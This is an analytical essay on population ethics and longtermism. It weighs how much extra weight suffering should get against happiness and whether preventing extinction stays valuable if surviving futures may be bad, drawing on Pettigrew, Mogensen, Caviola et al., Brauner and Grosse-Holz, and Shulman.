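All three cut the merged probability by one point. But for each unit of probability moved, A gains g, B gains g + ws, and C gains g but loses ws. B is therefore worth 1 + ws/g times as much as A, or twice as much on the symmetric view, as in the opening example. C breaks even at w = 1 and does harm at any higher weight.

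A funder who uses the merged probability could make three kinds of error. One is to misjudge how much a programme is worth. If the funder estimates the value of a point from programmes like A and applies that figure to B, B gets at most half the money it deserves. This does no damage if B is the only programme on offer and the budget is fixed, but it matters if the money could go to something outside the model, such as malaria nets.

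The merged probability can also rank A and B in the wrong order, which is a worse error. Suppose A could move one and a half points instead of one for the same cost. It would then reduce the merged probability by more than B does, so the funder would pick A, even though A is worth only 1.5 at w = 1 and B is worth 2. A is the better choice only if it moves more than 1 + ws/g times as many points as B for the same money, which is more than twice as many at w = 1 and more than eleven times as many at w = 10.

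The funder can also get the sign wrong and pay for something that does harm, as C does at any w above 1. If g and s are equal, a funder with a symmetric view (w = 1) makes this mistake only when more than half of the rescued futures are bad. At w = 10, just over one in eleven is enough.

The merged probability loses information, but it does better here than extinction risk alone. A funder who looks only at extinction would rank C first, A second and B last, which is the reverse of the correct order at every weight in the table. With the merged probability, the three programmes tie.

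In the bottom right of the table, A is still worthwhile at a weight of 100, even though survival as a whole is then worse than extinction, because A is stipulated to lead only to good futures. If the point it rescues instead split between good and bad in the same 98 to 2 ratio as other surviving futures, A would be worth +0.96 at w = 1, +0.78 at w = 10 and −1.02 at w = 100. A sign error therefore doesn't require a side effect. B, by contrast, helps at every weight. Kruus quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill making a related point about AI, that where a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way, improving its course is worthwhile even if its continued existence would be bad in expectation.

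A funder can use a merged probability as a rough guide to value rather than an exact measure. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post from January 2026, one commenter defends maxipok as a heuristic that could be useful even if its strong form is false. In the model, this defence holds when the options are all of one type. Among ten programmes like A, the best is the one that reduces the merged probability most. The heuristic fails when a funder uses it to choose between programmes like A and B, or cannot tell a programme like A from one like C.

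### Where other models put the suffering

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action's existential impact is the change in P multiplied by the old K, and its trajectory impact is the new P multiplied by the change in K. If the catastrophe is extinction, P is 1 − e and K is the average value of survival. For the intervention that lowers e by two points and raises q by half a point, the existential impact at w = 1 is 1.92 and the trajectory impact is −0.92, which gives the net gain of 1.0. At w = 10, the two impacts are 1.56 and −5.06. The break-even value x* is the rise in q at which they cancel.

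In the paper, however, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which usually includes futures of mass suffering as well as extinction. Programmes A and B then have the same existential impact, and an action that turned a hellish future into an empty one would have none, because neither P nor K would change. The formula needs a third term for how bad a catastrophe is when it happens. The paper does discuss very negative futures, and uses them to argue against the idea that nearly all futures are either excellent or close to worthless. But someone who took only the two-part formula from it would again be merging suffering risks with extinction.

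In the S × F model, by contrast, a future fails to count as survival only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A hellish future is far from zero, so it counts as survival and lowers F. The model therefore distinguishes it from extinction, and F could in principle be negative. But Forethought explicitly assumes that F is positive, "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower S", which rules out a sign reversal from the start. In a companion essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes reducing the risks of extinction and of takeover by misaligned AI as two ways to avoid "roughly zero-value futures". That description fits an empty future, but not a takeover that keeps sentient beings in misery.

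The same suffering futures thus lower the probability of survival in one model and the average quality of survival in the other. Sittler avoids this ambiguity by separating survival probability, population and quality of life. He sums P(t)N(t)Q(t) over time, where P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches time t, N(t) is the number of beings who matter morally then, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives. If Q is negative for most of the future, raising P generally does more harm than good.

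### Reaching a reversal through risk aversion

A sign reversal doesn't have to come from a high suffering weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gets one on a symmetric view of happiness and suffering by changing the rule for making decisions under uncertainty. His model has four futures:

- a long, happy future, in which 10 billion people at a time live superbly for a billion years, with a value of 10^19 and a probability of one in 100,000;
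- a mediocre or medium-length future, worth 10^11, which takes up nearly all the remaining probability;
- extinction within a century, worth 10^4, with a probability of one in 100;
- a long, miserable future, worth −10^19, with a probability of one in ten million.

A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. The other three probabilities adjust in proportion, so the bad outcome's share of them stays the same. The Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value, adding about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life, because the long, happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long, miserable one.

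Pettigrew then applies a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives more weight to worse outcomes. For a risk-averse person, the rule raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to a power. With a power just above 1.5, the ranking flips, putting the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion. Someone this risk-averse would prefer a guarantee of seeing 35 new species of bird to an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

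This risk aversion is less moderate when probabilities are tiny. Raising a chance of one in 100,000 to the power of 1.5 reduces it to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the worst outcome goes up by half. The weight of the miserable future relative to the happy one therefore increases by a factor of about 470. Without risk aversion, a suffering weight a little over 100 would reverse the sign in Pettigrew's example.

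So the result depends heavily on his assumption that the long, happy future is very unlikely. With the probabilities used for programmes A to C, where 88 per cent of futures are good, the same power gives the opposite result. At w = 1, cutting extinction from 10 to 8 per cent raises the risk-weighted value from 80.1 to 82.9. Risk aversion makes a sign reversal easier to reach, but how much easier depends on how likely the good future is to begin with.

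Pettigrew also argues that when a decision could seriously harm risk-averse people, even those who are not risk-averse should give them extra weight. For example, he thinks the leader of a roped group of eight climbers should turn back if three of them would rather do so. He stays neutral on what to conclude about extinction, but expects many readers to see the result as a reason to reject the longtermist theory of value he started from, or its consequentialist ethics.

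### What the model leaves out

The model has only two kinds of survival, and many futures don't fit neatly into either. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that a disempowered humanity might still be materially prosperous. Anyone using the model has to decide whether such a future is good, and how good.

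Whether a mixed future counts as bad depends on w. A civilisation with 99 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering is worth 98 at w = 1 and 89 at w = 10, but −1 at w = 100. As w rises, the share of futures that count as bad therefore rises while the break-even share falls, so the sign reverses at a lower w than the table of break-even shares suggests. A person can't use an estimate of q from someone with a different suffering weight in the formula without adjusting it.

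The model also leaves out time. Preventing one extinction event may only delay extinction until the next, a worry Mogensen discusses when he asks what the alternative to extinction is. Sittler considers a case where the risk is the same every century and efforts reduce this century's risk by some fraction. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would then add only one century to humanity's expected lifespan, whatever the level of risk. That would make preventing extinction much less important, but it wouldn't change the sign of its value as long as good and bad futures shrank in the same proportion. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends these models to risks that change over time, effects that fade at different speeds and value that grows.

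Finally, the model adds up happiness and suffering across everyone who will ever live and multiplies the totals by probabilities. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson calls the assumptions behind such sums impartiality, additivity and expected value theory. Someone who rejects additivity might say that no amount of happiness for some people makes up for the torture of others. No finite w can represent that position. As w grows without limit, q* approaches zero, so in the limit any chance of a bad future makes survival worse than the empty future.

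## How much weight suffering receives

The break-even share (q*) falls as the suffering weight (w) rises. The table gives q* for views across the range of w, assuming that a bad future contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness.

| View | What outweighs one unit of suffering | Break-even share (q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric total utilitarianism | 1 unit of happiness | 50% |
| Modest extra weight | 3 units, for example | 25% |
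| Heavy extra weight | 100 units, for example | 1% |
| Threshold view | A finite amount if the suffering is mild, nothing if it is extreme | 0% where the bad futures contain extreme suffering |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Nothing | 0% |

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering. If suffering is given extra weight, q* falls, but it stays above zero as long as that weight is finite.

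A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering, so in the model g becomes zero and the average value of survival is −qws. Happiness in the other futures cannot offset the suffering, so survival is on average worse than extinction whenever q is above zero, and a larger q widens the gap. If q is zero, survival and extinction are equal.

People often trace this view to the philosopher Karl Popper. *Compassionate Principlism*, a bioethics paper, quotes his remark that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. Someone could agree with that and still think enough happiness makes up for some suffering.

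On a threshold view, enough happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity. This view lowers q* to zero for futures with such suffering, and it also changes which futures count as bad. If 10^16 people are still to live and one in a billion has a life beyond the threshold, ten million people will have such lives. Someone with a symmetric view might call this future excellent, while someone with a threshold view would call it bad and might put q close to 100 per cent, even if both expect the same things to happen.

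### Gloor's four scenarios

The suffering weight alone doesn't tell a funder what to work on. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. An upside-focused view mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. He compares the two using four scenarios that all last equally long:

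- business as usual, in which life on Earth stays as it is now;
- astronomical suffering, in which space colonisation produces vast numbers of minds, 90 per cent of them in moderate suffering and 10 per cent in strong or unbearable suffering, with little or no happiness;
- small paradise, in which nobody suffers and everyone is extremely happy, but civilisation stays on Earth;
- astronomical paradise, which is the same thing spread across many galaxies.

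People with upside-focused and downside-focused views can agree that astronomical suffering is the worst of the four outcomes and a flawless astronomical paradise the best, but they differ on how far apart the outcomes are in value. On an upside-focused view, the biggest gap is between astronomical paradise and everything else, and small paradise may not even seem especially good. On a downside-focused view, it is between astronomical suffering and everything else.

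Suppose business as usual is worth 0 and astronomical paradise 1,000, while astronomical suffering contains 1,000 units of suffering, each worth −w. At w = 10, astronomical suffering is ten times as far below business as usual as astronomical paradise is above it. At w = 1 the distances are equal, so the priority depends on forecasts of how much a grant can change each probability. If a grant could move either one percentage point of probability from business as usual to astronomical paradise or two points from astronomical suffering to business as usual, the second use would do twice as much good. A funder who weighs suffering and happiness equally would therefore be downside-focused. At w = 3, a grant that could either add four points to astronomical paradise or remove one from astronomical suffering would do more good by adding to paradise (40 units against 30), even though the funder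 gives suffering more weight.

Gloor suggests that even people who care a great deal about happiness may have reason for pessimism if a utopia needs many things to go right at once, while a dystopia can come about in many ways. He guesses that a realistic astronomical paradise, one that allows for some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than the broad range of futures in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. But he also thinks that futures as bad as astronomical suffering are very rare, so the 40 to 1 ratio does not estimate how likely those futures are.

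Someone with a downside-focused view can still think survival is better than extinction. At w = 3 and q = 5 per cent, if a good future is worth 100 and a bad one −300, the average surviving future is worth 80, so preventing extinction is clearly good. But turning a bad future into a good one gains 400, so a funder who could do either equally easily should choose to improve the bad future.

### How ordinary people weigh happiness and suffering

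*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that divided 474 Americans into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt something like falling in love and the others something like torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. Their average answer was 75.6 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group imagined that everyone had a mixture of both feelings, and on average wanted people to be happy 75 per cent of the time. If people treat a share of possible futures like a share of a population, these answers correspond to w = 3 and a break-even share of about 25 per cent.

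Torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case even a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally would want more happy people than unhappy ones. Caviola and colleagues tested this with another 278 participants, again in two groups, using mild experiences and stating that the good and bad ones were equally intense, so that everyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average fell to 61.8 per cent in the group that judged a mix of happy and unhappy people, or roughly 1.5 happy people for each unhappy one, and to 60.4 per cent in the other group. The most common answer in both groups was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of all participants answered 50 or 51, giving suffering little or no extra weight.

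A stable value of w is hard to infer from these experiments. In a third experiment, 356 participants saw a happiness scale from −100 to +100, on which 1 point in either direction was a very mild experience. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy ones suffered extremely, the average participant wanted 82 per cent to be happy. If the scale is taken literally, someone who weighted happiness and suffering equally (w = 1) would want 99 per cent. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, the same calculation would require only 1 per cent, but the average answer was 62 per cent. Participants responded to intensity, but far less than any fixed weight would imply. Some may just have felt that most people in a worthwhile world should be happy.

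The extra weight on suffering also disappeared when participants judged the addition of one person. A group of 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy person to a neutral world 1.06 points above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and adding an extremely unhappy person 0.92 points below it. The difference between these distances was not statistically significant, and ratings were again symmetric in a further experiment with 369 participants. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole population differently from a change to it.

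The extra weight on suffering may also come from how the questions were asked. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* summarises two reviews of the research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, points out that participants were asked only when a world becomes positive overall. Someone might want 60 per cent of people to be happy before calling a world positive, and 60 per cent to be unhappy before calling it negative. That person's views would be symmetric, with a neutral zone in the middle, but the experiment would record extra weight on suffering. Also asking when a world becomes negative would settle this. The other reviewer objects that averages over people with different moral views may not describe anybody.

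The Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that promotes suffering-focused ethics, cites a much higher figure in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. It comes from a related study in which people said how many happy people a new world would need for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create it. The average was about 100. If that were a value of w, the break-even share would be only 1 per cent. But people may be reluctant to push the button because they would be causing suffering themselves, even when they think the outcome is good overall. A few very large answers can also raise the average.

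### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The main philosophical argument for giving suffering extra weight starts from an implication of total utilitarianism that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people whose lives are all worth +100, with no suffering. In a second world, 20 billion people live in torment, at −100 each, alongside many others whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. The first world has a total value of 1 trillion. The torment in the second world totals −2 trillion, but under total utilitarianism, just over 3 trillion barely good lives make that world the better one. If twice as many people were in torment, adding enough barely good lives would still make it better.

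Giving suffering a finite extra weight doesn't avoid this conclusion. At w = 10, the second world needs just over 21 trillion barely good lives, and at w = 100 just over 201 trillion. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable at 3 trillion is unlikely to accept it at a higher number.

Some defenders of suffering-focused views therefore propose the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world in which everyone is extremely well off and nobody suffers is never worse than a world containing vast numbers of beings who experience only extreme suffering, regardless of who else lives in the second world. No finite w is compatible with this principle.

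The principle compares two inhabited worlds, so applying it to extinction takes a further step. Suppose one world contains only a blissful person, and another contains the same person, vast numbers of people in torment and any number of happy people. By the principle, the first world is no worse than the second. If the blissful person makes no difference to the comparison, we can leave her out of both worlds, and an empty world is then no worse than one with all that torment and happiness.

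People with symmetric views can reply that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is strange because its numbers are strange, and that every theory in this area has strange implications. Arrhenius proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of principles that each seem very hard to deny. One bad implication is therefore not enough to rule out a theory, whether it is symmetric or suffering-focused.

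### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a threshold view from premises that don't mention thresholds for happiness. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, but asks what someone would have to give up to avoid it.

The argument has two main premises. One is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that adding any number of good lives, however good, makes the world worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those are only slightly bad.

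The premise about agony implies that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad ones, such as a million. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion, which contradicts the premise. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones, a single tortured life also outweighs any number of good lives.

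These steps also assume that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice have no bearing on which option is better. Dropping the last assumption has the odd result, observed by Derek Parfit, that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians could affect whether it is good to have children today.

The assumption that we can rank any two populations is easier to give up, but doing so helps very little, because we can still conclude that ten billion tortured lives, or whatever the number in the premise is, outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. The expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of having one were below one in a billion billion.

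Escaping the conclusion therefore requires rejecting one of the main premises. Rejecting the premise about agony most naturally means accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of torture. Rejecting the other means holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a version of utilitarianism with this result, in which deep goods such as autonomy and meaning always take precedence over trivial pleasures and pains. On this view, a future with such goods could be worth having even if it also contained huge numbers of slightly unhappy animals.

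He is also sceptical of one popular argument for a threshold. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Many readers sympathise with those who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city uses the child, which is wrong however much happiness it produces. When he imagines the child in a distant country, where her suffering does nothing for the city but rescuing her would destroy its happiness, he no longer has the same reaction.

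### Pinpricks, thresholds and large numbers

A common objection to strict negative utilitarianism is that it implies an empty world would be better than a world of a billion perfectly happy people if one of them once pricked a finger. Threshold views avoid this implication because a pinprick is far below the threshold.

But any threshold creates a sudden jump, and Toby Ord, who rejects negative utilitarianism, objects to this. One person suffering just above the threshold would be worse than a trillion people suffering almost as badly just below it. Defenders of a threshold can reply that a smooth scale is just as hard to accept, because it implies that enough pinpricks would be worse than a lifetime of torture. People who find the jump less absurd than the pinpricks have some reason to keep the threshold.

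Ord also argues that negative utilitarianism can recommend what is worse for everyone. If each person in a population would gladly accept an hour of pain for years of joy, a strict negative utilitarian would still prefer that they had neither. Caviola and colleagues note that someone can judge a life differently from the person living it without contradiction. Utilitarians who care only about pleasure do this too if they would force someone into a machine that produces blissful experiences. Ord's objection is strong when the same people get the joy and the pain. It has less force against someone worried about digital minds that suffer so that others can prosper, because those minds get nothing in return.

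Ord sees a different problem with a finite weight, which is that it's unclear what the units mean. If we measure happiness and suffering by how people trade them off in their own lives, w seems to be 1 by definition. But in the experiment with equally intense experiences, participants accepted that the people concerned would regard an hour of each as neutral overall, and on average they still wanted more happiness than suffering. This suggests that a weight above 1 can express a moral judgment on top of people's own trade-offs, whether or not that judgment is right.

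Critics also suspect that suffering-focused intuitions come from scope neglect, the tendency to respond to a problem without accounting for its size. Nobody can picture three trillion people, so we may underrate what their slightly good lives add up to. Consistent with this, Caviola and colleagues found that preferences shifted with scale when they asked 789 participants to choose between civilisations of different sizes, where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger one and 4 meant no preference. For happy civilisations, the average was 5.1 for a choice between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but 3.7 for one between one billion and ten billion. For unhappy civilisations, the average fell from 3.0 to 2.3, so the preference for the smaller one grew stronger. Participants may have stopped registering extra happy people while still registering extra unhappy ones. Some also mentioned overcrowding,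 though the instructions ruled it out.

Suffering-focused writers answer that biases could also work in the other direction. Evolution favours creatures that think life is worth its pains, whether or not it is. People also tend to value pleasures that relieve pain or boredom, and may mistake this for evidence that pleasure makes up for pain. These explanations weaken the intuitions on both sides, but we can't infer from them what w would be without the biases.

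### The world-destruction objection

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. A strict negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler ought to use it, since this would prevent all future suffering. Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection to negative utilitarianism. Simon Knutsson replies that it gives no reason to switch to ordinary utilitarianism, which has similar implications. If the ruler could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, a total utilitarian would have to approve.

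Knutsson's reply makes the two theories look equally bad in this respect, which does little to answer somebody who rejects both. Mogensen points out that threshold views rank outcomes without determining what anyone ought to do, so a person can hold one and also think that killing is wrong or that we have separate reasons to preserve humanity. He adds that the threshold might be so extreme that no life will ever reach it. Suffering-focused writers also argue against any attempt to cause extinction, because an attempt would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and could lead to catastrophes that leave survivors worse off.

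Pettigrew's risk-averse decision rule can also count against survival without giving suffering extra weight. An earlier version of his argument, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), puts the probability of a long, happy future at one in a million and that of a long, miserable one at one in a billion. The Happy Future Fund in this version, unlike the one in the later paper, raises the probability of misery by a third as much as it raises the probability of happiness. With these numbers, raising probabilities to a power of about 1.08 is enough to make the fund worse than doing nothing. Someone with that level of risk aversion would take a guaranteed 48 new species of bird over an even chance of 100 or none.

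## What surviving futures may contain

The suffering weight (w) determines how large the bad share (q) can be before survival becomes worse than extinction, but we still have to estimate the actual share. Because there are no earlier space-faring civilisations to count, people either extrapolate from life on Earth or reason about what future people would do with more power.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), do both and are cautiously optimistic. They focus almost entirely on futures in which humans or their successors colonise space, because those futures would contain nearly all the beings who will ever live.

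### Spreading life as it is now

Suppose civilisation spread to other planets much as it is today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average human life is probably good, since most people report more positive than negative emotions. Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, because 93 per cent of them live on factory farms. Wild animals' lives are much harder to judge, but most small ones die young and painfully.

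The result depends on the animals because there are so many of them. For every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and somewhere between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weight each being's welfare by its number of neurons, their model gives space colonisation a positive expected value, but the value becomes negative if they use the square root of that number instead. The square root gives small animals more weight relative to humans, so an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. They have little confidence in several other inputs, and say that changing those could change the sign again.

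They do expect fewer animals per human in the future, partly because wild populations have been shrinking. But scale can make up for low probability. A one-in-a-million chance that people spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets adds as much expected wildlife as Earth has now. Someone could therefore expect humans to reduce wild-animal suffering on Earth and still think human survival increases it overall.

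### The argument from preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz get further by asking what future people will want. As technology improves, people can shape more of the world to their preferences, so the value of the future depends on what those preferences are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare them with the ones we would have ourselves after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and plenty of time to think. Future preferences could be:

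- parallel to ours, so that future people value what we would value;
- orthogonal, so that they care about things that would leave us indifferent;
- anti-parallel, so that they see value exactly where we would see harm.

They consider parallel and orthogonal preferences both likely, and anti-parallel ones unlikely. Future people who care about ethics will have better conditions for reflection than we do, which should bring their views closer to our own reflected ones. If their values drift instead, there are far more ways to become unrelated to ours than exactly opposite. Future people might not care whether some kind of being is free, for example, but they are unlikely to specifically want it to be unfree.

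Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most human concern for others is positive, though sadism and hatred exist. They also expect laws to restrain people who want to hurt others. If 5 per cent of a society wanted to hurt some group and 95 per cent objected, fewer than 5 per cent would probably do it.

A civilisation might use vast numbers of sentient beings as tools, such as farm animals or digital workers, without caring how they feel. Some people might also create minds just to be happy, and others might create minds just to suffer, out of sadism or as a threat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument also relies on their expectation that minds designed for an extreme experience would produce far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than minds designed for a job. Since they expect many more people to want blissful minds than tortured ones, they think happiness could outweigh suffering even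 if most of the civilisation is indifferent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation spends 1 per cent of its resources on blissful minds and 99 per cent on digital workers whose lives are slightly bad. If a unit of resources produces 1,000 times as much happiness in a blissful mind as it produces suffering in a worker, the totals are 1,000 units of happiness and 99 of suffering. This future is excellent if suffering and happiness count equally (w = 1), but barely worth having if suffering counts ten times as much (w = 10). If the ratio were 100 instead of 1,000, happiness and suffering would almost cancel even at w = 1.

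Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space colonisation would be bad in expectation only on views that give fairly strong priority to avoiding suffering or other harms. They explain in a note that this doesn't require most futures to be good. They think good futures contain more net value than bad ones contain net harm, because people in good futures pursue value on purpose, while the harm in bad futures is mostly a side effect. In terms of the model, their argument relies more on the suffering in a bad future (s) being small compared with the happiness in a good one (g) than on q being small.

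### Suffering that nobody intends

Critics can accept that few people will aim at suffering and still be pessimistic, because so much suffering is unintended. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves list factory farming, slavery and war as cases where the side effects on the victims were worse than the benefits to those responsible. Orthogonal preferences can also cause suffering as a side effect. Someone who wants thriving ecosystems on other planets does not want the animals there to starve, but many of them would.

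Selection could make this worse. Groups that want to expand and fill space with life will tend to outnumber groups that don't, whatever those lives are like. Future people may also reason better about ethics than we do but still keep a pro-existence bias that helped their ancestors survive. Even if they make better choices than we would, the future may not be good on balance.

Digital minds may be especially easy to neglect, because they are even stranger to us than farmed animals. In 1921, an optimist about moral progress could have predicted that people would not cause much more suffering in the coming decades, and would have missed the rise of factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern would prevent much of the suffering of digital workers, since designers could probably remove most of it without losing much productivity. But fairly small savings have been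 enough to keep farmed animals in terrible conditions, even though most people say they care about animal welfare.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect future people to be good at cooperating, because a civilisation that wasn't would probably have destroyed itself before colonising space. Being good at cooperating should help people who have something to offer each other, but it does much less for a digital worker who owns nothing and can't leave. Game theorists have also shown that even powerful parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both.

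Another reply is that great value may be hard to create. Many people think a very good world needs a combination of things, such as freedom, friendship and knowledge, and that a world with only some of them would be far worse. They would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant illusions. If they are right, simple bliss isn't worth much. Suffering doesn't need such a combination, because a world that contained only intense physical pain would already be terrible. In the example of the blissful minds, someone who counts simple bliss at a hundredth of its face value has 10 units of good against 99 of suffering, so that future is bad even at w = 1.

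A person who thinks only pleasure matters can ignore this reply, but it is more of a problem for someone who expects future people to pursue our values and thinks those values are complicated.

### Changing course and helping others

If humans survive, they can later decide that space colonisation is a mistake and stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value and think it is fairly small. People careful enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have colonised space in a relatively good way, while indifferent or malicious people would carry on.

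They illustrate this with made-up numbers, assuming that good and indifferent people are equally likely to control the future and that a decision-maker is undecided between a suffering-focused view and a more balanced one. On the suffering-focused view, colonisation is worth −10 if good people are in charge and −100 if indifferent people are. On the balanced view, the corresponding values are 100 and −5. The average of the four values is −3.75. If good people can call colonisation off, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, but the −100 is unchanged.

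Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings we would care about, and that future people would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing the harm they find. They also assume that people spend 40 times as much on things we would value as on things we would find bad in themselves. On these assumptions, about 5 per cent of these resources goes to relief on average and 2.5 per cent to new harm, so survival prevents about twice as much harm as it causes.

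They describe the inputs as wild guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to the ratio of 40 to 1. At 10 to 1, new harm takes 10 per cent and relief only 4.5 per cent. The two are equal at 21 to 1. The calculation also leaves out harm that people cause by accident, which worries the critics most.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that work against extinction can also prevent smaller catastrophes and promote cooperation, and that other beings might colonise space if humans didn't. These arguments, which make up the rest of the case, don't concern what surviving futures contain.

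### Whether happiness costs as much as suffering

The efficiency claim has an earlier source in a blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), imagines "hedonium", computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. Either would be so much more efficient than ordinary life that, in a civilisation that made a lot of it, everything else would hardly affect the total. If H is the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule and D is the pain that dolorium produces per joule, then

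net pleasure ≈ H × (energy spent on hedonium) − D × (energy spent on dolorium).

Shulman's default assumption is that H equals D. In animals, the worst pains may well be stronger than the best pleasures, but he thinks evolution explains this, because a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex increases it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that animals quickly move away from a source of pain, so a painful event may need to be more intense than a pleasant one for the animal to learn as much from it. Boredom also stops an animal from enjoying one thing indefinitely when it should be doing something else. These reasons need not apply to a mind that someone designs from scratch.

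If H equals D, the balance depends on what people choose to make. On the symmetric view, the outcome is good as long as they spend more energy on hedonium than on dolorium, so even weak benevolence could be enough. The margin must be larger if suffering gets more weight or if D is greater than H. If dolorium is ten times as efficient as hedonium, hedonium must receive more than ten times as much energy as dolorium for the outcome to be good at w = 1, and more than a hundred times as much at w = 10.

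Several readers of the post doubted the symmetry. One pointed out that stimulating a nerve is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. He suspected that good states are more orderly than bad ones, and so need more resources to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage because the link was useful to animals, and that artificial minds don't need it.

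Another reader worried that if a powerful group wanted to fill space with hedonium, its rivals could demand resources and threaten to make dolorium if the group refused. The futures with the most happiness could then also be the ones with the most suffering. Someone else asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats of torture. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to devote few resources to such threats, because carrying them out leaves everyone worse off.

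A more basic objection is that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. Knutsson (2017) compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear is more energy-efficient than pride. One philosophical proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference a being can notice, but it isn't clear what that would mean for future hardware. A machine could accumulate a huge number of noticeable differences without suffering very badly. Knutsson also points out that dolorium might be cheaper or easier to build even if the two kinds of hardware are equally energy-efficient.

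Total pleasure per joule also doesn't measure intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce a lot of moderate pleasure or a little extreme pain, and that difference matters to people who think no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. If people mainly act to satisfy needs, there may be nothing better than complete contentment, while suffering can keep getting worse.

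Shulman gives a good reason not to infer the limits of designed minds from the limits of animals. That leaves us with little evidence about designed minds in either direction, so equality is only a natural starting guess.

### A few futures may contain most of the suffering

Bad futures could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor tentatively suggests that suffering risks might follow a power law, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total harm. Deaths from war, disease and famine may follow the same pattern.

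Suppose bad futures become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in suffering. Out of 781 equally likely bad futures, 625 contain 1 unit of suffering, 125 contain 10, 25 contain 100, 5 contain 1,000 and one contains 10,000. That one future accounts for 52 per cent of the expected suffering, and the worst six account for 77 per cent. The average is about 25 units, although most of the bad futures contain only 1.

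The model depends on the average suffering in bad futures, which can be far higher than the typical amount. If a good future contains 25 units of happiness, the symmetric break-even share is about 50 per cent. Someone who used the typical amount of suffering instead would put the share at 96 per cent, and could easily think survival was safe when it wasn't. History is a poor guide to the average because the events that matter most may not have happened yet. Gloor therefore finds it only slightly reassuring that there has been no third world war or dystopian world government.

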